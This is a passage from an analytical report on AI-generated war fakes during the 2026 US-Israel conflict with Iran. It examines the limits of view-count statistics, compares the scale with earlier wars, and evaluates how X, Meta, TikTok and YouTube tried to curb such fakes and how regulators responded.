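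Some of the other clues are weaker. Cyabra notes that the hashtag #israelterroriststate had appeared in earlier campaigns that it linked to Iran, but anyone angry with Israel might use it. Within hours of the US military releasing footage of strikes on Iranian planes, accounts were claiming that the planes were only painted on the runway. Cyabra takes the speed of that response as a sign of central production, but one person could have come up with the story and others copied it the same afternoon.

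The location of the operators would be better evidence. Cyabra says the account it calls the "key leader" is in Iran, although the account claimed to be in Los Angeles. That may be right, but Cyabra does not explain in its report how it determined the location, and one account in Iran would not establish who ran the rest.

Like Alethea, Cyabra sells detection of such campaigns, and it is an Israeli company reporting on Israel's enemy. It has not published enough evidence to support its conclusions, though its interests do not show that it invented the views or the bursts.

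Cyabra's numbers also changed as people repeated them. On 18 March, Benson and Novoselsky (2026) attributed all 145 million views to TikTok accounts over the first two weeks of the war, but the original report covers eight days and four platforms. Comparing a figure like this with another requires the dates, platforms and exact unit from the first publication.

### Which side the fakes favoured

Cyabra's report of 9 March counted only material that favoured Iran, so it can't show what share of the war's AI fakes did. The Decoder nevertheless cites Cyabra for the finding that most of them served pro-Iranian propaganda.

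NewsGuard's list is better evidence, since it covers false claims about the war in general. Marchl and colleagues found that these claims overwhelmingly favoured Iran and that only a handful had started with Iranian state media. They thought the small number might be partly because bombing had damaged Iran's leadership and its state broadcaster.

An earlier NewsGuard count seems to conflict with this. Lahiri (2026) reported for Euronews that NewsGuard had found 18 false claims from Iranian sources in the first week of the war, compared with five in the two weeks before. Both findings could be right if Iranian outlets mostly repeated claims that others had started.

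Some fakes also targeted the Iranian government. EDMO's list of the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU in March includes AI-generated or misleading material favouring Israel and the United States, such as pictures of Iranian officials disguised in women's clothing. ASL19 describes accounts opposed to the Islamic Republic that used AI-generated images to suggest that the state was losing control. Much of that material may have been in Persian, so an English-speaking team would be more likely to miss it.

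There is no reasonable basis for giving a percentage, but most of the widely seen fakes probably favoured Iran. This may be partly because the American and Israeli militaries could publish real footage of successful strikes, so their supporters had less need to fake it.

### What a view is

BBC Verify's "hundreds of millions" of views covers many AI-generated videos and fake satellite images. The fake of the Burj Khalifa burning had tens of millions of views alone, so a few clips could account for much of the total. BBC Verify's total and Cyabra's both combine view counts from platforms that define a view differently.

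On X, a view means that a logged-in user saw the post in their feed, in a search or on a profile. According to X's *About view counts*, X can count the same person more than once, and authors add to the total when they look at their own posts. TikTok counts a view when a video starts to play. Winnin, which compiles video statistics, quotes TikTok as excluding replays and adds that there is no minimum watch time, so a fake counts as viewed even if someone swipes past it after half a second.

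To turn views into people, one has to know how often the average viewer saw the material. If V is the number of views and k is the average number per person, the number of people is

V / k

If each person accounted for an average of five views, the 145 million views would represent an audience of 29 million people. If the average were 20, the audience would be just over 7 million. Only the platforms could calculate the average, and even they would struggle to recognise someone who saw the same clip on both TikTok and X. It could be high, because people who follow war news closely probably saw a great many of these posts.

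Reposts can inflate a count of how many different messages people posted. For *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades*, Mehmetcik (2026) collected 1,386 X posts that responded to Trump's statements about the war. A single chain of retweets made up 55.8% of them, and counting that chain as one message would cut the sample to about 614. Mehmetcik kept the copies to study how messages spread, but a count of different messages would have to exclude them. The posts were not AI fakes, though retweets of a popular fake could inflate a count in the same way.

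Reposts can inflate view totals too. If a researcher's data lists the original post's views beside every retweet, adding up the column counts the same views repeatedly. Separate uploads of a clip each have their own views, so adding them is correct, but one person who sees five uploads adds five views to the total.

View totals from different studies may also overlap, so adding them together could count some views twice. Cyabra's second investigation, which ran to 23 March, found 47 inauthentic accounts with more than 40 million views, 17 million of them from one account. The accounts posted AI-generated videos of military funerals, distressed American soldiers and grieving children. The 11 accounts that Tuquero found posted similar videos, and some of them could be among Cyabra's 47.

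Even an exact number of viewers would not show how many people believed what they saw. Some recognised the fake, some read a correction underneath it, and some were fact-checkers. Likes and comments are no better a measure of belief. Cyabra counted 9.4 million "engagements", about one for every 15 views, but a comment saying "this is AI" also counts as an engagement.

### What nobody could count

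All these totals leave out private messages. Someone can download a clip from TikTok and send it to a family group on WhatsApp, where researchers can't see it or count its viewers. X's view counts also leave out people who see a post embedded on another website, and online view counts don't include people who see a clip on television.

Counts can also miss deleted posts. A researcher who starts collecting data in April will miss a video that a platform removed in March, along with its views. Counts can therefore understate the number of fakes more on platforms that remove them quickly than on platforms that leave everything up.

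Platforms also limit what outsiders can collect. X's basic access for researchers allows searches of only the previous seven days, so Mehmetcik's study relied on a company that archives older posts. Community Notes data is easier to get, but it covers only posts on X that somebody thought worth correcting.

A total for AI fakes also leaves out recycled and video game footage, including the game clip of a fighter jet that had 70 million views. Adding such footage would better show how much false footage people saw, but someone would first have to find the original of each clip.

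| Source | Dates in 2026 | What it counted | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, reported by The Decoder | First two weeks of the war | Different AI-generated images and videos | Over 110 | Leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or could confirm |
| BBC Verify | About the first week | Views of AI-generated videos and satellite images | Hundreds of millions | Very broad figure, with only a few of the fakes identified |
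| Cyabra, first investigation | 28 February to 7 March | Items, and views of them | Over 37,000 items, over 145 million views | Conflicting descriptions of the items |
| Cyabra, second investigation | Up to 23 March | Views of posts by 47 accounts | Over 40 million | May overlap with other studies |
| Marchl and colleagues | Up to 13 November | False claims about the war | 169 | Combines AI fakes, recycled footage and real footage called fake |
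| EDMO | March | Fact-checking articles about the war | 665 | Many articles can cover one fake, and AI is not separated out |
| Full Fact | Up to 13 March | Miscaptioned videos and AI-generated images | At least 15 and eight | Small sample from one organisation |
| ASL19, on Factnameh | 28 February to 8 April | Fact-checks and investigative reports | 92 | Includes many subjects other than AI fakes |

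## How the scale compares with earlier wars

Early on 4 March, the fifth day of the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify wrote that the war "might have already broken the record" for AI-generated videos and images going viral during a conflict, according to EBU Spotlight. Marc Owen Jones, a propaganda researcher in Qatar, made a similar claim. Copeland reported for BBC Verify that experts saw an "unprecedented wave" of AI-generated misinformation.

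Sardarizadeh's claim is about how many AI fakes went viral. It could be true even if most of the war's false material was old footage, or if a fake from an earlier war had more views than any from this one. A direct test would count the AI fakes that passed a set threshold, such as a million views, on the same platforms over the same number of days in each war. Nobody appears to have done this, so the evidence is indirect.

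### Ukraine and Gaza

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, people mostly passed off old footage, video game clips and what Dale calls "crude fakes" as pictures of the fighting. No widely available tool could yet turn a sentence into a convincing video, so that war is a low baseline for the scale of AI fakes.

By October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the Gaza war began, anyone could use an image generator. The New York Times described the online propaganda as "larger than anything seen before", but according to Brookings, an American think tank, AI content was a small fraction of the misleading claims and recycled images in the war's early days. Tuquero (2025), in *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran*, notes that PolitiFact had debunked footage from the video game Arma in both wars.

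AI-generated fakes became common as the war in Ukraine went on. In November 2025, AI-generated pictures of Ukrainian soldiers crying or surrendering were among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU, according to EDMO's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025). AFP found the logo of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, on a video of supposed deserters. Better tools are the most likely reason for the increase, since the two sides were the same as in 2022.

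### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the fighting lasted 12 days. Tuquero quotes Emmanuelle Saliba of the digital forensics company Get Real Labs, who told BBC Verify that she knew of no earlier conflict in which people had used generative AI "at scale". Factnameh's *The First AI War*, an analysis by Iranian fact-checkers based in Canada, makes the same claim.

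Some of the same publishers and themes returned in 2026. The Tehran Times, which later posted the fake satellite image of an American radar, shared a video in June 2025 captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced the video to a TikTok account that regularly used AI to make scenes of destruction. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a fake of an Iranian missile convoy that got 2.1 million views and a fake of an Israeli peace protest that got 4.9 million.

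The three most-viewed fakes of the 2025 war had over 100 million views between them, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. That is an average of more than 33 million each, and the 2026 fake of the Burj Khalifa burning had "tens of millions". The most popular fakes of 2026 may therefore have had no more views than those of 2025. BBC Verify's figure of hundreds of millions for 2026 covers many fakes, so comparing it with the total for three videos would exaggerate the growth.

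The Cipher Brief also credits EDMO, the European fact-checking network, with finding that generative AI produced more of that war's misinformation than older methods did. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) says only that AI videos of the war were the false content that spread most widely. A few very popular AI videos could account for that even if old footage still outnumbered them.

Iranians could post much more real footage in 2025 than in 2026. When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, Factnameh expected the usual outdated pictures but found none, because residents were posting so many genuine ones. In 2026 the internet blackout began with the bombing, which made it easier to fake scenes inside Iran. But the best-known fakes of both wars showed Iranian attacks on other countries, so the blackout can't explain most of the increase. Israel discouraged people from sharing pictures of damage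 in both wars.

The Reuters Institute has since suggested that the 2026 war may be the first in which generative AI played "a key role". That is hard to reconcile with what Saliba and Factnameh said about 2025, unless "a key role" means more than use at scale.

### AI in X's Community Notes

The most consistent data covering several years comes from Brookings, which searched X's Community Notes for words related to AI. X publishes all the notes its users write, including the many that never appear under a post. About 1.5% of notes contained an AI-related word around the 2024 US election, compared with 7% to 8% in early 2026.

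Users had written more than 5,000 such notes since the war began. Brookings found that the number had reached its highest point since generative AI tools became widely available, a period that includes June 2025. This finding is the best direct evidence for Sardarizadeh's claim, but it has several weaknesses.

The 5,000 notes include some that were not about the war, because the search terms covered AI but not Iran. A note about a fake celebrity advertisement in March, for example, would be counted. One popular fake can also attract many notes, so the total is not a count of fakes or of posts about the war.

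The terms were also broad. They included "bot" and the AI model names "bard", "claude" and "palm". A note would match if it accused a real person of being a bot or said that a video was not AI-generated. A note about the real hotel fire on the Palm in Dubai might also match.

Broad search terms affect the total more than the trend. If irrelevant matches made up one percentage point in both periods, the relevant share rose from 0.5% to between 6% and 7%, a proportionally steeper increase. Irrelevant matches could explain the rise only if they had become much more common. Mistaken accusations may have become more common, since people who have seen many fakes are quicker to suspect AI. Some users said that genuine videos of Netanyahu were AI-generated, and a note repeating that claim would count as evidence of AI content.

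The rise also began before the war. Brookings mentions surges in AI-related notes after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence involving immigration agents in Minnesota. AI's share of all notes then stayed at 7% to 8% for about two months. If the number of AI notes reached a record while their share stayed level, users must have been writing more notes on other subjects too. At that share, 5,000 AI notes would mean roughly 63,000 to 71,000 notes in total. The war seems to have increased the amount of disputed material on X without making AI a much larger part of it.

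The notes also do not cover TikTok, Facebook or Instagram. A fake that moved from TikTok to X would enter the series only when an X user wrote a note about it.

### What European fact-checkers counted

EDMO's monthly figures include fact-checks on every subject and cover material from many platforms. EDMO told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that it sends a questionnaire each month to 55 fact-checking organisations. Between 31 and 34 replied in each of the months below.

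| Month | Fact-checking articles | About AI material | Share | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | Israel-Iran war |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | Louvre theft, Hurricane Melissa |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% | Ukraine, immigration |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% | Venezuela, protests in Iran and the US |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% | Winter Olympics, Epstein files |
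| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | US-Israel war on Iran |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | Football World Cup |

EDMO announced a record share of fact-checks concerning AI in June, October and November 2025, and again in January 2026. In *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025), EDMO linked the growth to new AI software and expected it to continue. By January the share was one in five, according to *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026). That month's fakes included Venezuelans celebrating the American capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, and protesters in Iran. The share fell by three percentage points in February, according to *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026).

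The war supplied 39% of all fact-checks in March, but the AI share of fact-checks only equalled January's record. This seems to conflict with EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026), which on 26 March described an "unprecedented flood" of AI videos. The figures and the description could both be right, because the AI share would stay the same if recycled footage increased as fast as AI fakes did. Fact-checkers also have limited time and published only 57 more articles in March than in January, so the number of articles would probably not have doubled even if the number of fakes had.

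A rough estimate from EDMO's figures is that 165 of March's AI articles were about the war, or a quarter of all the war articles. This assumes that AI featured in the same proportion of March's 1,025 articles on other subjects as in February's articles. About 173 of March's AI articles would then be on other subjects, and the rest would be about the war.

Fact-checkers published fewer than 147 articles on AI war fakes in June 2025, because that month's total of 147 includes unrelated fakes, such as one of the activist Greta Thunberg drinking a cocktail. They therefore probably published more in March 2026. But they had 31 days of war to cover that month, compared with only 18 days between the first Israeli attack and the end of June 2025. The estimate for March 2026 works out at about five articles a day, and the upper limit for June 2025 at about eight. These figures are evidence of a record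 monthly total, but not necessarily of a faster daily pace.

Worldwide figures from ImageWhisperer, though weaker, also show no jump in the AI share. ImageWhisperer uses a Google database to collect fact-checks by 49 organisations, according to its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report*. AI featured in 35% of the claims in its sample in February and 33% in March, when military conflict was the leading subject. Later figures put the share at 34% in April and 25% in May. The most common type of false claim in March was old media in a new context, according to ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) for that month. ImageWhisperer's percentages are higher than EDMO's, perhaps because it uses different organisations and labels, so only the changes over time are worth comparing.

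### How much of the growth came from this war

Sardarizadeh was probably right about the number of viral fakes. AI fakes were rare in the early months of the Ukraine and Gaza wars, so only the June 2025 war could plausibly have had as many. The notes on X and the estimate from European fact-checks both suggest there was more AI material in 2026 than in 2025, and BBC Verify's judgment carries some weight because it checked material from both wars. But none of this is a count of viral fakes, and a specialist working through hundreds of new videos may remember the previous war's fakes less clearly.

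The evidence that this war made AI the main form of wartime deception is much weaker. At most about half of the European fact-checks of the war were about AI, and the rough estimate based on February's rate is a quarter.

AI fakes have become more common since June 2025 for two reasons. AI's share of European fact-checks rose from 10% to 20% by January 2026, before the war began, as tools improved and people used them for every big news story. The war then brought much more false material of all kinds. European fact-checkers published 665 articles about the war in March, compared with 212 about the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. If a quarter of the articles had been about AI fakes in both wars, the number of those articles would have risen from 53 to about 166 only because the second war lasted longer and produced more false claims.

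European fact-checkers wrote 127 more articles about AI material in March than in February, but only 13 more than in January, which had several crises of its own. Any estimate of how many articles the war added therefore depends on the month used for comparison. Without the war, fact-checkers would probably still have written 200 or more in March.

The June 2026 figures also suggest that AI fakes follow whatever is in the news. By then the war accounted for only 1% of European fact-checks, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). Yet the share of fact-checks that involved AI rose by four percentage points from May, probably because people were making fake videos of women in football stadiums.

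## What the platforms did and whether it worked

On 3 March 2026, the fourth day of the war, X announced that it would stop paying some users who posted AI-generated videos of the fighting, although the videos could stay up. Meta, TikTok and YouTube already had rules about labelling AI content. None of the four companies appears to have published figures showing whether its measures reduced the number of people who saw unlabelled fakes.

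### X's 90-day rule

Nikita Bier announced that X would suspend users from Creator Revenue Sharing for 90 days if they posted "AI-generated videos of an armed conflict" without disclosing that they were made with AI, and permanently if they did it again (quoted in 404 Media, 2026). X would identify violations from Community Notes, or from metadata and other signals left by AI tools.

The rule was X's first requirement to disclose AI content of any kind, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). It applied only to videos posted by people in the payment programme. It did not cover AI-generated photographs, such as the fake of the US embassy in Riyadh, as The Times of Israel's *X to crack down on AI-generated war footage* points out. Gizmodo found it unclear whether X would also penalise misleading videos made without AI. As written,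 the rule did not cover the clip of an American warship from the video game War Thunder.

The main argument for the rule is that it removes a reason to post fakes without restricting anyone's speech. If Bier was even roughly right that most of these accounts wanted money, cutting off their pay should discourage many of them. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, called the policy "a great complement" to Community Notes, which already reduce the reach of posts they correct. Silverman and Mantzarlis thought her praise hypocritical, because she had helped restrict US travel for five people who research disinformation or help regulate platforms, but they considered the rule a step in the right direction.

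### One clip under the rule

People on X reposted a ten-second video of a missile barrage on Tel Aviv without the original notice that it was AI-generated.

The rule applied only to users in X's payment programme, however many people watched the clip. Before applying it to a user who reposted the clip, X would have to check that the user was in the programme, which a blue tick alone would not show.

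If the user was in the programme, X could check the file for signs of AI. Sora may have made the clip, in which case the original probably contained metadata, but a screen recording would not. X seems to use other signals too, though inconsistently. Its "Made with AI" label was optional at launch, according to *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) by the technology site Roboin, but X soon began adding it automatically to some posts, and users could not remove the labels X had added. Roboin then uploaded AI images from several services for *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026). X labelled some and not others, whether or not the service supported C2PA, the standard for recording a file's origin.

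Roboin tested still images, so X may do better or worse with video. Bier did not say in the announcement whether an automatic label would count as disclosure or as evidence that the user had failed to disclose.

If X found no sign of AI in a file, it would need a Community Note to apply the rule. Silverman and Mantzarlis examined notes published by 2 March, the day before X announced the rule, so their figures suggest what it would have caught. They found 11 posts, with over 36 million views in total, that had visible notes about unlabelled or misleading AI material on the war. Another 38 proposed notes, on posts with 47 million views, had too few ratings to appear.

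If each note was about a different post, visible notes covered 22% of the posts and 43% of the views. Some of the other notes may have appeared later. But the sample leaves out fakes that nobody had written a note about, and includes still images, which the rule did not cover. A 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of Community Notes are never published, according to an AFP report in the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi.

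Even when a post gets a note, the note may come too late. 404 Media describes a fake video of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem, which got a note but had been shared thousands of times. Bier's announcement did not mention taking back money that a post had already earned, so a user whose clip drew most of its views on the first day might be paid for them and lose only later income.

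### Who had something to lose

Whether the rule discourages someone depends on what else the account earns. Let q be the chance that a fake leads to a suspension, L the income the account would lose over 90 days, and g what the fake earns. On average, posting it loses money if

q × L > g

For example, q could be 22%, the share of posts with visible notes in Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample. A commentator who earns $200 a month from ordinary posts has $600 at risk, so the expected loss would be about $130. At the rates Timothy Graham estimated for BBC Verify, a fake with two million paid views would earn at most $24, much less than this commentator's expected loss.

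The rule gives established creators a much stronger reason to be careful than it gives the operators of disposable accounts, such as the 31 that Bier attributed to one man in Pakistan. An account set up to post war fakes has no honest income to lose. Its owner can keep posting until X suspends the payments and then try again with another account, although X's identity check makes that harder.

People who post many fakes are more likely to be caught. If each fake independently has a 22% chance of getting a visible note, someone who posts ten has a 92% chance of getting at least one note. If the chance is only 5% per fake, the 92% falls to 40%.

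### Signs of enforcement on X

When Bier announced the rule, X had already identified dozens of accounts spreading fake war videos, according to Tress. AFP later asked X how many accounts it had stopped paying, but X did not respond, according to AFP's report in The News International. X does not appear to have published a figure since.

Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP in mid-March that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI-generated content about the war. He pointed to an AI clip, posted by a blue-tick account, of a supposed Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike on Israel. The clip had more views than Bier's announcement of the rule. Bier had asked a premium account to label a video of the Burj Khalifa burning, and that video was also still online, with more than two million views.

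ISD later found unlabelled AI videos with millions of views in the BRICS4CLICKS network and concluded that X was enforcing the rule inconsistently. The study covered 28 February to 27 March, so some of the videos may have predated the rule.

These examples show that many fakes stayed visible, but they are weaker evidence about whether X suspended payments to the people who posted them. The rule let X suspend payments while leaving a fake online, and outsiders cannot see whether it did. Bodnar's impression that creators had not been discouraged is more relevant, but without a count from before 3 March, it is hard to tell whether they were posting less than they would have otherwise.

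X also took the stronger measure of removing accounts. By the time ISD published its findings in April, X had removed many accounts in both of the networks ISD studied, including Verified4War's main account, "Times of Iran News". ISD could not tell whether X knew the accounts were connected. New accounts had joined the networks during the study as X removed old ones, so the removals probably disrupted the networks without ending them.

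### Changes to X's payments after March

In July X began using Grok to find accounts that beg for engagement and remove them from the payment programme, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection*. This measure was better suited than the March rule to a network like Verified4War, which relied on such pleas. X could penalise a post that begged for engagement without establishing whether its video was AI-generated. Grok was unreliable at judging war footage, but recognising a plea for replies is much easier.

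X then replaced the whole programme. Under the old one, users could earn money by copying other people's posts or deliberately provoking anger (Mercante, 2026, *X creates a new revenue model for creators*). Allegra Jacchia, who leads X's work with creators, called the old programme's incentives "misaligned" (Pavithran, *New rules revealed*), but she was complaining about copied content rather than war fakes.

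Since 8 September, users have had to apply to the new programme, Original Content Rewards, and X says it decides within three business days. X can therefore examine an account before paying it, and could reject a supposed news agency that keeps changing its name.

X's Original Content Rewards programme should make it less profitable to repost someone else's fake. But original content includes photos and videos that users create themselves, according to Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026), so a person who generates a new fake of a burning city could claim to have created it. Payments also still depend partly on how many verified users see a post.

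It is unclear how the March rule applies to the new programme. Pavithran, describing the changes, restates the penalty as suspension from Creator Revenue Sharing, which no longer exists, but adds that repeat offenders can permanently lose future payments. Applicants must also follow X's general rules for paid creators, so X could presumably still reject or suspend someone for unlabelled war videos.

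By November, X was also offering invited users cash to post videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches new bonus program for video creators*). Because X chooses whom to invite, it can exclude users known to post fakes.

### Meta and the video of Haifa

The most detailed account of how a platform handled an AI war video comes from the twelve-day war of June 2025. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* concerns a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that claimed to be a news source. On 15 June, a user in the Philippines used the page to post a video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from Haifa in northern Israel. AFP had found a very similar video to be AI-generated.

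Six users reported the post, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a human reviewer. The systems queued it for outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but the fact-checkers never got to it. The post had more than 700,000 views.

Meta left the AI-generated video up because it removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). On 10 March 2026 the Oversight Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video, but ruled that Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label. Meta's policy staff had looked at the video only after the board took the case, and decided it was too late for a label to matter.

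The board's decision describes how Meta's labels and ratings work:

| Measure | How a post gets it | Effect on its reach |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Info" label | Meta detects AI metadata in a still image, or the user discloses AI use | No automatic reduction |
| "High Risk" or "High Risk AI" label | Meta's policy staff review the post after someone refers it to them | No automatic reduction, though people who reshare it may see a warning |
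| "False" or "altered" rating | An outside fact-checker rates it, in countries other than the US | Meta may show it to fewer people |

Meta could not automatically label AI videos, so deceptive users could avoid a label by not disclosing that they had used AI. Its labelling of still images was also unreliable. When Indicator audited the platforms' AI labels in October 2025, Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 AI-generated test images.

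Fact-checkers' ratings can reduce a post's reach, but Meta extends a rating only to identical or nearly identical copies. The board thought the text added to the Haifa video might have prevented a match. Weeks later it found several other versions on Meta's platforms, none of them labelled.

Meta's rules about deceptive accounts eventually worked better than its rules about AI. Meta investigated only after the board asked who ran the page. It then disabled three administrators' accounts for misrepresenting their identity, inflating engagement and having links to an already disabled account, which removed the page and the video. The page had been eligible for Stars, a programme that lets viewers pay creators. Meta could have investigated the false news outlet earlier without deciding whether the video was real.

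Some board members thought Meta should show such posts to fewer people as well as label them. Events in 2026 partly support this view, since some labelled fakes still drew millions of views and fooled people who commented on them. But a widely viewed fake may still deceive fewer people with a label than without one.

The board can overturn Meta's decision about a particular post, but Meta is free to reject its policy recommendations, as WITNESS points out. The board made seven recommendations in this case, and Meta replied on 8 May. Mansour writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta declined to create a separate set of rules for AI content. Meta said it already met the recommendation on detecting dangerous misinformation in a crisis and had partly implemented three others, on showing where content came from, detection tools and watermarks.

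Meta was still assessing whether it could follow the two recommendations most relevant to unlabelled war videos, which were to use the high-risk labels more often and to explain its penalties for failing to disclose AI use. Khaled Mansour, the board's co-chair, warned that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it was replacing its fact-checking partners in the United States with a Community Notes system. Brookings points out that a company can move its own staff to deal with a crisis but cannot control how many volunteers turn up. Volunteers also depend on fact-checkers. In Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample from X, 21 of the 49 notes cited a fact-checking website.

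### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok requires users to label realistic AI-generated scenes and bans some misleading ones, including fake crisis events, even if they are labelled. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes and can remove videos or suspend payments for creators who repeatedly fail to do so. Both policies are broader than X's rule because they also cover unpaid users and subjects other than war.

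There is little public evidence of how well either company enforced its policy during the war. TikTok removed accounts that had posted AI-generated clips of women in Iranian uniforms, but copies kept appearing, and Tuquero found AI-generated American soldiers on both platforms. Enforcement was therefore incomplete, but its effect cannot be measured without knowing how many fakes the companies removed.

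### What the law requires

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, an online platform does not count as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provides. Sokhal's *Missiles That Never Flew* explains that courts have read this broadly, so platforms are generally not liable for AI-generated war videos that their users post. The law does not protect the person who made the video, but that person may be anonymous or abroad, and a fake image of a burning city may not break any American law. The platform's protection is less certain if its own AI tool made the video, because the company may have helped to create it.

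The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and security that arise from their services, though it does not require platforms to remove every falsehood. It suggests labelling deceptive AI images, among other measures. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law. It found that X's blue ticks misled users about who had been verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The decision did not concern AI fakes, but two of the three findings are relevant to them, since many fakes came from accounts with blue ticks and researchers struggled to count them. A separate part of the investigation, into whether Community Notes and other measures were effective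 against manipulation, was still open at the time.

### Blue ticks for Iranian officials

Sanctions law can restrict what a platform sells to a government even if that government's posts are legal. On 12 February, before the war, Tech Transparency Project's *Iranian Officials Get Premium Treatment on X Amid Protester Crackdown* identified more than two dozen blue-tick accounts belonging to Iranian officials and state-controlled media. They included the account of Ali Larijani, who later claimed that Iran had captured American soldiers, and two accounts of the Tehran Times, which later posted the fake radar picture.

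Since 2022 the US Treasury has let Iran's government use free, publicly available social media services. Selling the government a premium subscription therefore appears to violate sanctions, and X's own policy forbids sanctioned users from buying one. A blue tick is strong evidence of a subscription but not proof of payment, because X has given some popular accounts free subscriptions.

X did not respond to the Tech Transparency Project. After the magazine Wired flagged five of the accounts to X, the platform removed the ticks from four, and within days 16 accounts had lost theirs. It is unclear from the total whether the Tehran Times still had a tick when it posted the fake. Engadget's *X could be breaching US sanctions on Iran, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that on 12 March the Tech Transparency Project found a blue tick on a new account for Mojtaba Khamenei, the new supreme leader.

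Removing ticks from accounts that reporters name does not stop those accounts from posting or other accounts from subscribing. Al-Alam, an Iranian state television network, apparently lost its tick after an earlier report in May 2025 and later got it back. The report was about sanctions and did not examine whether the accounts posted AI fakes.

### How to tell whether a measure worked

X could test the March rule by comparing accounts in its payment programme with similar accounts outside it. Suppose paid accounts posted 1,000 unlabelled AI war videos in the week before the rule and 600 in a later week, while the other accounts went from 2,000 to 1,600. The other accounts' total fell by 20% even though the rule didn't threaten their income, perhaps because interest in the war was fading. Without the rule, the paid accounts' total would probably also have fallen by 20%, to 800, so the rule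 would account for about 200 of the 400-video drop.

The comparison would have to include AI-generated still images, which the rule did not cover. If paid users switched from videos to still images, a fall in videos would make the rule look more successful than it was.

The most useful figure for judging labels and notes is how many views a fake received before the correction appeared. If a fake gets four million views and the label appears after 3.6 million, at most 10% of the views included the label. A platform could therefore report that it had labelled every fake it found and still have warned very few viewers.

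X could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing how many accounts it suspended, how much money it withheld, what triggered each suspension and how many views the post had by then. Outside researchers would also need to check a sample of posts, including ones X decided not to penalise, to estimate how many fakes it missed.

The Oversight Board set a similar standard for its recommendation on Meta's detection tools. It will consider the recommendation implemented only when Meta publishes data on how the tools perform in different languages and countries, for comparable periods before and after the change. The data must also show whether Meta's crisis protocol was active. The protocol was active during the twelve-day war, but Meta did not change its automated moderation, and the Haifa video went through the same systems as any other post.
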